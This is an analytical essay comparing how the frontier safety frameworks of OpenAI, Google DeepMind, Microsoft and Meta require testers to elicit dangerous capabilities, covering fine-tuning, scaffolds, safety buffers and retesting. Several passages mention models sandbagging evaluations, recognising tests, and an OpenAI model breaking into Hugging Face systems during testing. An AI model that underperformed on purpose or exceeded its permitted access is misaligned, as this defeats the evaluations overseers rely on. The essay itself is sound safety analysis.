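|---|---|---|
| Customer of an app or programming interface | Write prompts, add tools, build a scaffold, try repeatedly | Top settings, negligible refusals, best scaffolds |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Also train the model on chosen examples | New tests if the change makes the old report inapplicable; fine-tuning implied |
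| Anyone, after OpenAI publishes the weights | Train the model freely and strip out its safeguards | Fine-tuning named explicitly |
| Thief with a copy of the weights | The same | No mention in the clause |

The argument for this arrangement is that a test should measure a danger someone could cause. Users who can only chat with a model cannot retrain it, so a score obtained by retraining exaggerates what they could do and could lead OpenAI to restrict a model whose users could not reach the dangerous level. Fine-tuning a separate version for every misuse vector also takes time, and OpenAI was releasing models more often. OpenAI does not give this as its reason for changing the rule, though it does give faster releases as a reason for relying more on automated tests.

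When OpenAI enables fine-tuning or releases the weights of an existing model, the framework treats the model as a new release if the earlier report on its capabilities no longer reasonably applies. Findings about a model offered through a chat product therefore do not automatically apply once its weights can be downloaded.

The clause deals less clearly with theft of a model's weights. Under version 2, OpenAI must meet its High standard of security once a model reaches the High threshold. Suppose testers assume that nobody outside will hold the weights, skip task-specific fine-tuning, and find the model below High. The framework would then not require the stronger security, which would make theft easier and the testers' assumption less safe. A thief could then do the fine-tuning that the testers skipped. The beta avoided this problem because it based security requirements on the rating without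 safeguards, which included fine-tuned versions. OpenAI could treat theft as a form of expected access and fine-tune to account for it, but the clause does not tell testers to do so.

Even when no attacker could fine-tune a model, testers can do so to counter sandbagging and to get an early idea of the capabilities that better prompts and scaffolds will elicit later. A rule that depends only on the attacker's access leaves out both uses.

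Version 2 covers hidden abilities in a separate list of "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet treat as full risk categories. For sandbagging, the framework suggests that testers either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would score if it were trying. Task-specific fine-tuning would be an obvious candidate for such a method. However, OpenAI lists these steps as a "potential response", so this list does not require testers to fine-tune a chat model to check for sandbagging.

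### A finding that rests on a lower bound

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Testers may also have missed something that already existed on the day of the test, and watching for later advances will not necessarily solve that problem.

The statement is correct, but a below-threshold finding seems to need the opposite kind of bound. Let *E* be the score that testers obtained and *T* the score at which the model would be dangerous. Let *G* be the most that better elicitation could add, in the hands of the attackers in the threat model, for as long as the finding stands. Knowing that *E* is less than *T* is not enough. The finding holds only if

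*E* + *G* < *T*.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when an attacker can get it to complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and testers get it to complete 40 percent. The finding that the model is below the threshold is correct if better techniques could add 15 points, but not if they could add 25. The test doesn't measure this possible gain, *G*, so the estimate has to come from other evidence, such as a record of how much each new scaffold has improved older models.

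OpenAI states that it builds this uncertainty into its assessments, but it does not explain how. It may do so through the "indicative thresholds" of its automated tests, which are scores fixed in advance that show a model *may* have reached the dangerous level. In the example, a score of 40 percent would have exceeded an indicative threshold of 35 percent. If OpenAI sets these thresholds well below the dangerous level, the gap works as a safety buffer. But Version 2 does not require a gap of any particular size, and Anthropic's experience with its sixfold buffer suggests that OpenAI would find it hard to justify a specific size.

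The other remedy is OpenAI's promise to follow changes in elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". On this reading, a below-threshold finding is provisional. It means that the expected attackers cannot get the dangerous result with current methods, and that OpenAI will check again when the methods change. This is a reasonable basis for selling access to a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, provided someone does check again.

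Version 2 is weaker here than its reasoning requires, because it sets no date for retesting a model already on sale. The framework applies to new and updated deployments, and its examples include new frontier models, more capable agents, changes in access and updates with unexpectedly large gains. These examples don't cover a better scaffold released by someone else. The phrase "reassess our evaluations" might mean running the old model again with the new scaffold, or only using that scaffold on the next model. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, six months of accumulated improvements were enough to require a full test. The beta's prompting scenario would also have helped readers interpret the phrase, but version 2 has no example scenarios.

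OpenAI notes that when it distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model already found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. (To distil a model is to train another, usually smaller one on its outputs.) This avoids repeating tests on near-identical models. But if testers under-elicited the original, the finding for the new version rests on the same mistake, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

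### Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives

Version 2 divides testing into two forms. Scalable Evaluations are automated tests that use simpler tasks as proxies for the dangerous ability, and OpenAI runs them on every covered model before deployment. Deep Dives are slower investigations that can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies with people and assessments by independent evaluators.

OpenAI explains the division by the pace of its releases, since advances in reasoning had let it produce better models more often and with less additional training. These advances also made the beta's rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute less reliable, because a model could gain an important ability without a doubling. Version 2 drops that rule and ties testing mainly to deployment. OpenAI will also test a model still in training, but only if its forecasts and threat models suggest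 that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Automated tests suit some kinds of elicitation well. Once engineers have built a scaffold, they can run it on hundreds of tasks overnight and repeat them on the next model. But such a test won't show that the model needed only one hint to solve a problem, or that a biologist would have asked the question differently. A specialist in a Deep Dive can spend an afternoon following up a promising answer. The elicitation clause mentions neither expert prompting nor red-teaming, so in version 2 their use depends largely on whether a Deep Dive takes place.

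OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that are actually over the capability threshold, and recall is the share of models over the threshold that get flagged. Recall matters more when an evaluation finds that a model is below the threshold, and weak elicitation lowers it. Recall is also very hard to measure, because measuring it requires a set of models known to be over the threshold, and only tests of the same kind can identify them.

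The procedure gives testers more reason to investigate a high score than a low one. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, OpenAI's reviewers may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. They may also order a Deep Dive when they want more evidence, but they are more naturally prompted to do so by a score above the threshold. Experts may therefore never examine a model that scored low because its scaffold was poor. OpenAI's introduction mentions "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests, without specifying how often, and these would help if they included models that had passed.

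### Who decides

OpenAI submits the results in a Capabilities Report to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or recommend a Deep Dive. Version 2 calls for "holistic judgment", which includes considering whether the results are methodologically sound, so the group can reject a reassuring score that came from careless elicitation.

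The group can do so only if it learns how the testers worked. The Capabilities Report must contain the results and any noteworthy observations that affect their interpretation. Version 2 does not specifically require an account of the scaffold, the number of attempts or the hours of expert work. OpenAI is more precise about tests of its safeguards, for which it suggests recording red-teamers' success relative to the resources they used. The same measure would suit capability tests, because the group would learn much more from knowing that specialists failed after two hundred hours than from knowing only that they failed.

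The group also has no rule for how certain it must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance. The same objection applies to capability findings. Version 2 sets no confidence level for them, unlike METR's example protocol, and it does not treat a model as over the threshold when testing is inconclusive, unlike version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's reviewers may still choose caution, as the company did in August 2026 when it tightened controls on its Astra model because the model *might* be Critical.

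The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision and can act without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, but nothing requires the committee to examine how testers elicited a result.

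Outside checks have become less certain since the beta. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods, at intervals chosen by the Safety Advisory Group or on request. These auditors could have asked to see the fine-tuned versions. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It also promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, but may summarise or redact the details.

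### When OpenAI publishes the weights

The fine-tuning clause applies most clearly when OpenAI releases a model's weights. Suppose OpenAI has sold access to a model through its website, has found it below High in biology and cybersecurity, and now wants to let anyone download it. The release is a significant change in the conditions of deployment. The old Capabilities Report described what people could do with the model through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI would need to test again to find out what people could do by retraining it.

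The testers would start from a version that rarely refuses and use the best scaffolds available. They would then fine-tune it for each relevant category, as the beta had required for every model, probably with different training for biology and for hacking. The clause does not specify how much training is enough. Because the target is the high end of expected elicitation, a brief run that a hobbyist could afford would fall short if the threat model includes better-funded groups.

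The result would matter more than usual because most of the safeguards in version 2 only work if OpenAI runs the model. OpenAI can monitor requests, block an account or limit access to trusted customers while the model is on its own servers, but not once a copy is on somebody else's computer. The new owner can also train away the refusals. OpenAI would therefore have few ways left to make the release acceptable if the fine-tuned version reached High, and would be relying almost entirely on the test result if it stayed below.

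OpenAI could still compare its model with others already available. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a competitor releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions concern safeguards, so they do not excuse weak elicitation. A fair comparison would require equal effort on both models, since fine-tuning the competitor's model more skilfully would make OpenAI's look safer than it is.

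The lower-bound statement applies here, but the usual remedy isn't available because OpenAI can't recall released weights if a later test puts the model over the threshold. The estimate of *G* would therefore have to hold for as long as people use the model. Version 2 calls for fine-tuning in this situation but not for a larger margin.

### The announced rewrite

OpenAI announced another change to the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The announcement followed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and an incident in which an OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging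 Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way.

OpenAI described plans for monitoring, alignment and security but did not announce a change to elicitation, although the Hugging Face incident gives some reason for one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. He did not attribute this to poor elicitation in the reported remarks, and people can misjudge a model even when its test scores are accurate. But the incident shows that underestimating a model can cause harm before the model is released. Version 2 concentrates its tests on models that OpenAI intends to deploy, whereas the beta called for tests throughout training. A framework that covers training properly would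 have to restore some of that earlier testing.

It is also unclear who would run the tests. The beta gave that job to the Preparedness team, but Version 2 names no team in its place. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations as its approach develops.

OpenAI appears not to have released a new version of the framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 elicitation clause is still the latest one it has made public. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new laws, and wrote there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and linked to the April 2025 framework. In that version, Version 2, OpenAI had said it expected to update the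 document before any model reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's practice has since changed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but did not make clear whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release. A safety case would be a natural place to justify an estimate of *G*, since it has to support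 each claim with evidence.

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry, based on perplexity and used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is the exponential of −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*_i. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

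Testers can calculate a model's perplexity without a scaffold, an expert or a cooperative answer, which avoids much of the difficulty of elicitation. For the same reason, perplexity cannot replace the framework's tests. Two models with equal perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do with a terminal and a good scaffold, and perplexity does not show whether either could help a novice make a weapon.

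## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. It lists three later versions on its website: 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026). Since version 2.0, the elicitation requirement has been one sentence instructing testers to consider the systems people will probably build with a model. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, told testers to consider what an attacker could do. Google DeepMind relies on a safety buffer to allow for the gap between rounds of tests.

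### From "state of the art" to "appropriate"

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had no elicitation clause, but its definition of capability partly served the same purpose. In a footnote, it defined a model's capabilities to include whatever would result from "reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". A model therefore reached a Critical Capability Level if foreseeable fine-tuning would take it there, even if nobody at Google had done that fine-tuning. Anthropic's 1 percent rule also included further work in its definition of a dangerous model, but limited that work by cost rather than foreseeability.

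Google DeepMind listed elicitation under future work. It was preparing to give its testers "state of the art elicitation techniques" so that they would not underestimate its models' capabilities.

Google DeepMind makes a weaker promise in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It will "seek" to give the model under test "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that the results are "more likely" to cover the systems people will probably build with it as well. Version 3.0 (2025) repeats the promise word for word.

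The word "seek" commits Google DeepMind only to an attempt, so a test might still comply if it used a poor scaffold because a better one was not ready in time. The word "appropriate" leaves the choice of scaffold to the company. OpenAI's standard is the "best presently-available" scaffold, and an outsider would find it easier to show that a scaffold fell short of that standard than to show that it was inappropriate.

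The sentence also doesn't mention refusals or fine-tuning, although "other augmentations" could include fine-tuning. Google DeepMind defines its capability levels by the danger a model poses "absent mitigation measures", and it lists safety fine-tuning among those measures. A tester who counted refusals as inability would therefore be measuring the model with a mitigation in place. But the framework sets no limit on refusals during testing, whereas OpenAI's testers must use a version that hardly ever refuses.

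A general word such as "appropriate" is useful because it can cover both a biology questionnaire and a week-long hacking exercise. It would work better if Google DeepMind had to explain why it considered each test's set-up appropriate.

### Likely systems and realistic attackers

Testing a model in the systems it is likely to be used in often gives the same results as testing what an attacker could do with it. If most customers use the model in coding agents, and criminals use the same agents, one test covers both. The results differ when an attacker would build something that ordinary customers would not.

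For example, if businesses mainly use a model to write software, the likely system is a coding agent that has a command line and works for an hour. A ransomware gang with $200,000 to spend might build its own scaffold, add a library of known software flaws and run the system two thousand times against one hospital. In a set of ten hacking exercises, the ordinary agent might solve two and the gang's system seven. If the danger threshold is five, the model exceeds it only when judged by the gang's system.

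Testing a model as part of a larger system can also overstate the help it gives to novices. For example, a drug company might connect a model to its private databases and laboratory robots, and have biologists check its answers. Such a system is likely, but a novice trying to make a weapon could not use it.

For accidents, the systems likely to be built with a model are the better reference point, because there may be no attacker. If a company lets an agent manage its computer network unattended, the risk depends on what the agent can do with the access the company gives it. The attacker-based standards in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 2 of OpenAI's fit this case badly.

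The word "likely" is ambiguous. It could refer to typical systems, or to any system that somebody will probably build. If ten thousand developers use a model and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of building an unusually powerful scaffold, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent. On the broader reading, testers would have to consider untypical systems like this, including the ransomware gang's.

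Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) divide capability gains that do not come from a better base model into three kinds: more computation while answering, improvements such as scaffolds, and "restricted assets" that only some users have, such as a state's private collection of undisclosed software flaws. Google DeepMind's testers can imitate the extra computation and many of the scaffolds, but they may not have access to the restricted assets. They argue that rules based on a model's training compute and data become less effective as these gains grow. Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

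### The 2026 wording

In version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind added inference compute to the list of augmentations, removed the words "more likely", and tied the choice of likely systems to "the specific threats and risk scenarios" behind each capability level. The new sentence comes closer to an attacker standard because, if a scenario involves a ransomware gang, testers now have a reason to consider what that gang would build. However, it still includes the words "seek" and "appropriate".

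The scenarios have also changed. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned a "low-resourced actor" in version 2.0, but concerns "low to medium resourced actors" in version 3.1, who could presumably afford better scaffolds and more attempts. Google DeepMind does not specify how much money or skill a medium-resourced actor has.

In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google DeepMind writes that other actors "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and that evaluations must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up that work. This lets it also use evidence of how fast its own AI research is progressing when it assesses the research thresholds.

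Version 3.1 relies on this evidence even more. Under version 2.0, a model reached the lower research threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. Version 3.1 requires that it "has been used" to do so. Google DeepMind can observe such use without elicitation, but a model that could accelerate research does not reach the threshold until someone has used it to do so.

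### Early-warning tests and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its main dangerous-capability tests "early warning evaluations". It sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, and the distance between the two is the safety buffer. The alert should come early enough for Google DeepMind to prepare before the model, or an improved version of it, reaches the Critical Capability Level.

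Version 1.0 specified the size of the buffer. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design tests that it was "confident will be passed" before a model came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the dangerous capability level.

If the alarm level is exactly one-sixth of the dangerous level, this schedule leaves no margin for error, because a model just below the alarm level at one test could be just below the dangerous level at the next, after a sixfold increase. Anthropic used the same sixfold buffer but tested after every fourfold increase, which left a 1.5-fold margin for error. But Google DeepMind wanted to be confident that its alarm would go off in time, so its testers had a reason to set the pass mark lower to allow for their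 own mistakes.

The later versions contain no such figures.

| Version | Elicitation | When Google DeepMind tests | What may follow an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding count as capability | Aim of every sixfold compute increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress | A hold or additional protocols if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | "Appropriate" scaffolding, for likely systems | "Regularly", and after exceptional gains | A response plan, possibly with a hold |
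| 3.0 | Same as 2.0 | For the first external release, and for later versions with material gains | A response plan, or more tests if the danger is distant |
| 3.1 | Adds inference compute and threat scenarios | Before the first external release, and for later versions whose gains could undermine the case for release | A response plan, possibly with a new alert threshold |

Under version 3.1, when Google DeepMind trains a model further, it checks the new version with general benchmarks and sometimes with shorter forms of the early-warning tests. It repeats the full assessment only if it finds a material gain and believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It can skip the assessment for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges the risk would be acceptable even if the model were over the threshold.

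These triggers depend on changes to the model, so version 3.1 does not require a new test if an outsider publishes a much better scaffold for a model already released. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind planned to retest as fine-tuning methods improved, even if the model had not changed. It now says it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate. It also monitors its models after release.

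### When the buffer is large enough

A safety buffer can make up for some weak elicitation. For example, a test might have twelve hacking exercises, with the dangerous level at nine solved and the alert threshold at six. If a model that could solve nine with the best scaffold solves only seven with the testers' scaffold, it still triggers the alert, and Google DeepMind can investigate further. If it solves only five, it doesn't trigger the alert, and the testers report a dangerous model as safe.

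The buffer also has to cover any improvement before the next test. Let *b* be the buffer, *g* the amount by which testers underrate the model and *d* the improvement before they test again. A silent alarm guarantees that the model stays below the dangerous level only if

*g* + *d* ≤ *b*.

In the example, *b* is three exercises. If better tools and training add two before the next test, the buffer is large enough only if the testers underrate the model by no more than one. Testing more often reduces *d* and leaves more room for *g*, but it cannot make up for an elicitation gap larger than the whole buffer. Covering a gap as large as the one that the Naptime scaffold revealed in GPT-4 Turbo would require an alert threshold so low that many harmless models would reach it.

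Google DeepMind's own description suggests a much smaller buffer. The glossary of version 3.1 places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the Critical Capability Levels to account for the speed of progress between assessments. By that description, the buffer covers *d*. If it is only just large enough for that, it leaves no room for *g*. The framework's call for conservative evaluations could justify a larger margin, but Google DeepMind does not say how much larger.

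A buffer, which lowers the alert threshold a little, gives even less protection against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately fails can score far below its real ability.

### What an alert triggers

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually applies the safeguards for that level. In version 1.0, the company said it would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model crossed the threshold before safeguards were ready. Version 2.0 weakened this to a plan that "may" include a pause. The response plan sections of versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a pause.

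Version 3.1 of the framework allows Google DeepMind to update the alert threshold if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the dangerous level. This is sensible if the old test was so easy that every new model would trigger the alert. But if the judgement that the model is distant relies on the same weak scaffold as the original test, raising the threshold removes some of the margin meant to protect against error. The framework does not require testers to improve their elicitation before making that judgement.

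### Cyber alerts and Gemini 4 Argon

The clearest cases of a model crossing an alert threshold without reaching the capability level itself are in cybersecurity. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that did this for "Cyber Uplift Level 1", which concerns help with high-impact attacks. Testers used eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. They tested autonomous hacking separately, with exercises ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty. The set-up included a Linux machine without a graphical display and software that let the model use tools.

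In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document. To check this finding, an outsider would need to know how Google DeepMind judged the model's distance from that level.

Google DeepMind published much more about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and separate elicitation sections for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation (the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations). The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has no elicitation section, but it has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The report also covers independent external testing in all three areas.

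Google DeepMind says it "cannot rule out" that Argon without safeguards is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, according to a passage from its report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same applies to a new Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Version 3.1 of the framework introduced these tracked levels for harms that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind added safeguards in response to the findings. Thezvi notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models and that the effect on the results is unclear. He also complains that, despite the report's 217 pages, he often could not tell what the published scores meant.

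The framework does not require Google DeepMind to publish this much. Its main disclosure commitment is that the company aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A finding that a model is below the threshold depends most on elicitation, but it does not trigger that commitment. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

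## Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, G42 and the developers with no elicitation clause

In its December 2025 comparison of the twelve published frameworks, METR looked for an intention to run evaluations in a way that does not underestimate the model's full capabilities. It found this intention in seven frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. It did not find it in those of xAI, Magic, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Google DeepMind's one-sentence promise to "seek" appropriate scaffolding was enough for METR to include its framework in the first group.

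METR counted intentions, so the figure shows how many developers acknowledge the problem but not how much work they have promised to do about it. Anthropic's four-sentence clause counts the same as Amazon's single phrase. The figure is also out of date, because Anthropic removed its clause in February 2026 and Meta replaced its own with a much longer one in April. None of the twelve companies is based in mainland China, so the count doesn't show whether any Chinese developer has made a similar promise.

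The lack of an elicitation clause matters more in some of the five frameworks than in others. METR counts nine frameworks with capability thresholds, including all seven that have an elicitation clause. The other two are from xAI and Magic, so these developers can find that a model is below a threshold without having committed to any particular effort to elicit its capabilities. METR finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, so elicitation matters less there.

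### Microsoft's clause and the screen before it

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is unusually specific about technique. It calls for "concerted efforts at capability elicitation", such as fine-tuning the model on the capability under evaluation, having several copies of it work together, refining its prompts systematically, or connecting it to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". The last phrase is more demanding than Google DeepMind's "appropriate" scaffolding. For example, a tester has not maximised performance on hacking tasks if adding a decompiler, a program that turns finished software back into readable code, would raise the model's score.

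Microsoft's wording has a gap because testers can fine-tune the model *or* prompt and scaffold it well. Suppose a model completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks as it stands, 45 percent after fine-tuning, 50 percent with a good scaffold and 65 percent with both. If the dangerous level is 60 percent, a tester who takes the "or" literally can stop at 50 percent and report that the model is below the dangerous level. Doing both would better serve the clause's stated purpose, which is to understand the model's "full capabilities", but Microsoft does not require it.

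Microsoft also wants testers to extrapolate from the resources they use to those of the actors in its threat models, much as Anthropic did in version 2.2. Microsoft's thresholds describe these actors mainly by skill. The "high" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, concerns experts with a PhD who develop a novel threat, or people with a science or engineering education who develop a known one. Microsoft publishes no figures for the actors' money or time, so outsiders cannot check the extrapolation.

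The clause doesn't mention refusals, and Microsoft's definition of a "low" rating makes that omission more serious. A model is rated "low" for these weapons if it "does not respond to queries" about developing and delivering them, or gives only information that is already public. Microsoft uses this scale both before and after it adds safeguards. The definition makes sense afterwards, when the question is what users can get from the product, but before safeguards, a model that has the knowledge and refuses to share it could also be rated "low". Microsoft lists refusal training among its safeguards, so the first rating ought to come from a version without it. A limit on refusals during testing, like OpenAI's, would have made this clear.

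Microsoft first screens models with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, which uses benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. Only models that show frontier capabilities go on to the deeper assessment, where the elicitation clause applies. The screen saves Microsoft from running expensive tests on its many small, fast models. It works if dangerous abilities rise together with general ones, but a model trained heavily on finding software flaws might do well at hacking and remain ordinary at spatial or mathematical reasoning. Microsoft accepts that general benchmarks are only the most useful indicator now available, and plans to move towards testing dangerous abilities directly.

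The screen also covers existing models that Microsoft fine-tunes, but only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computation as the base model's training did. If Microsoft does not know how much computation went into another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In its first policy, by contrast, Anthropic assumed that work costing 1 percent as much as the original training could make an apparently safe model dangerous. Brief fine-tuning targeted at one dangerous skill would fall far below Microsoft's threshold.

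Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) required the company to repeat its deeper assessment, which involves full elicitation, at least every six months. Since February 2026, Microsoft repeats it only when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for instance because customers can now fine-tune the model. Microsoft explains the change in its change log as alignment with "emerging industry standards". It still runs the benchmark screen every six months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools.

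The framework is better at assigning responsibility for the quality of the effort. Testers must record their methods, their assumptions about the model and any concerns about the evaluation's validity. The executives who approve a release must then judge whether the recommendation reflects "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". This is a modest standard, since an honest tester can still build a bad scaffold, but it gives executives a reason to ask what the testers tried.

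### Meta's rewrite

Meta's first framework, as METR quotes it, tied elicitation to particular attackers. Meta prepared the test version of the model to account for the tools and scaffolds that "a particular threat actor might seek to leverage". It could also consider the cost of an attack and whether the actor could obtain computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory.

Considering cost makes a test more realistic, but it also gives the developer a reason to discount a success. Suppose testers get a model to complete a damaging break-in, but only with $500,000 of computation. A fraud ring with $50,000 could not repeat this, so Meta could reasonably treat the attack as out of the ring's reach. But if the price of running the model halved every six months, the ring could afford the attack in about twenty months. Meta could respond in time if it still controlled the model, but not if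 it had published the weights, as it has often done. For an open release, the relevant cost is therefore the lowest that attackers will face while the model is in use.

On 8 April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description fits the elicitation requirements. The new framework keeps the provision on costs but no longer refers to a particular attacker's tools. Testers now account for any tools and scaffolds in the current ecosystem that could enhance the model.

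Meta writes that it assigns risk levels "with maximum elicitation in mind", but it limits the maximum to the scaffolds and tools available in the planned deployment. Testers "may" fine-tune the model on relevant tasks or make a helpful-only version. If Meta is considering publishing the weights or offering a fine-tuning service, testers "will" train the model on the dangerous domain to try to find the upper limit of its capabilities. The principle is the same as OpenAI's, but Meta explicitly names the fine-tuning service.

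Meta makes firm, specific commitments for tests in which the model acts as an agent. Testers will supply a scaffold optimised for the task and make sure, through training or prompting, that the model can use its tools. They will also allow a large budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, up to either the longest text the model can handle at once or the point where more tokens stop helping. They will read the transcripts for failures that are "spurious or easily-fixable", a distinction also found in METR's elicitation guidelines. One weakness of the budget rule is that a model may reach its text limit while its performance is still rising, and an attacker could continue by having the scaffold save notes and start a fresh session.

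For cybersecurity, the amount of elicitation depends on how Meta plans to use the model:

| Planned use | What testers assess |
|---|---|
| Internal use and further development | The base model |
| Meta's own products, or access through a programming interface | The model with added scaffolding and tools |
| Published weights, or an interface that allows fine-tuning | All of the above, plus the model after fine-tuning |

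The ladder works for assessing misuse by customers, who can do more as Meta gives them more access, but it works poorly for internal use. Meta's engineers have the weights, large amounts of computing power and the skill to build good scaffolds, so the model may be most capable inside the company. Anyone who stole it at that stage could also fine-tune it. Meta's framework covers theft and internal use as sources of chemical and biological risk, but under the cyber ladder, an internal model gets the least elicitation.

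Meta also publishes example pass marks, which make it possible to see how much weak elicitation its cyber tests can tolerate. The first stage uses simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model's chance of success within ten attempts is below 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that it does not exceed the "moderate or lower" level. For a single challenge, the required success rate per attempt, *p*, follows from

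1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.75,

which gives a *p* of about 0.13. If all the challenges in a category were equally hard, a model could therefore reach the mark by succeeding in about one attempt in eight. A model with a true success rate of 26 percent would still reach it if a poor scaffold cut that rate in half. Meta treats a model that reaches the mark as high-risk until testers have tried it on harder challenges.

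In the second stage, a model counts as high-risk if, for example, it completes at least one attack on a realistic company network within ten attempts without setting off standard defences. Small defects in the scaffold are more likely to change the result here than in the first stage, because a long attack fails if the model fails at any step. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, the company's new flagship model, Muse Spark, solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in the Cybench benchmark at the first attempt, but none of the ten scenarios in the harder CyScenarioBench. Meta rated the model's cyber risk moderate or lower, citing the gap between its abilities and those an attack would need. The size of that gap depends on how well the testers equipped the model for the harder scenarios.

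Readers can at least look into this, because Meta's new framework requires it to publish "details about elicitation, time and resources spent" with each major release. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's have no such requirement. The Muse Spark report has an appendix on scaffolds and test configurations. Its summary of capability results presents the model "as-is" in its reasoning mode, which suggests those scores do not come from a version fine-tuned for the tasks. The framework allows testing without such fine-tuning here because Meta released Muse Spark only through its own service.

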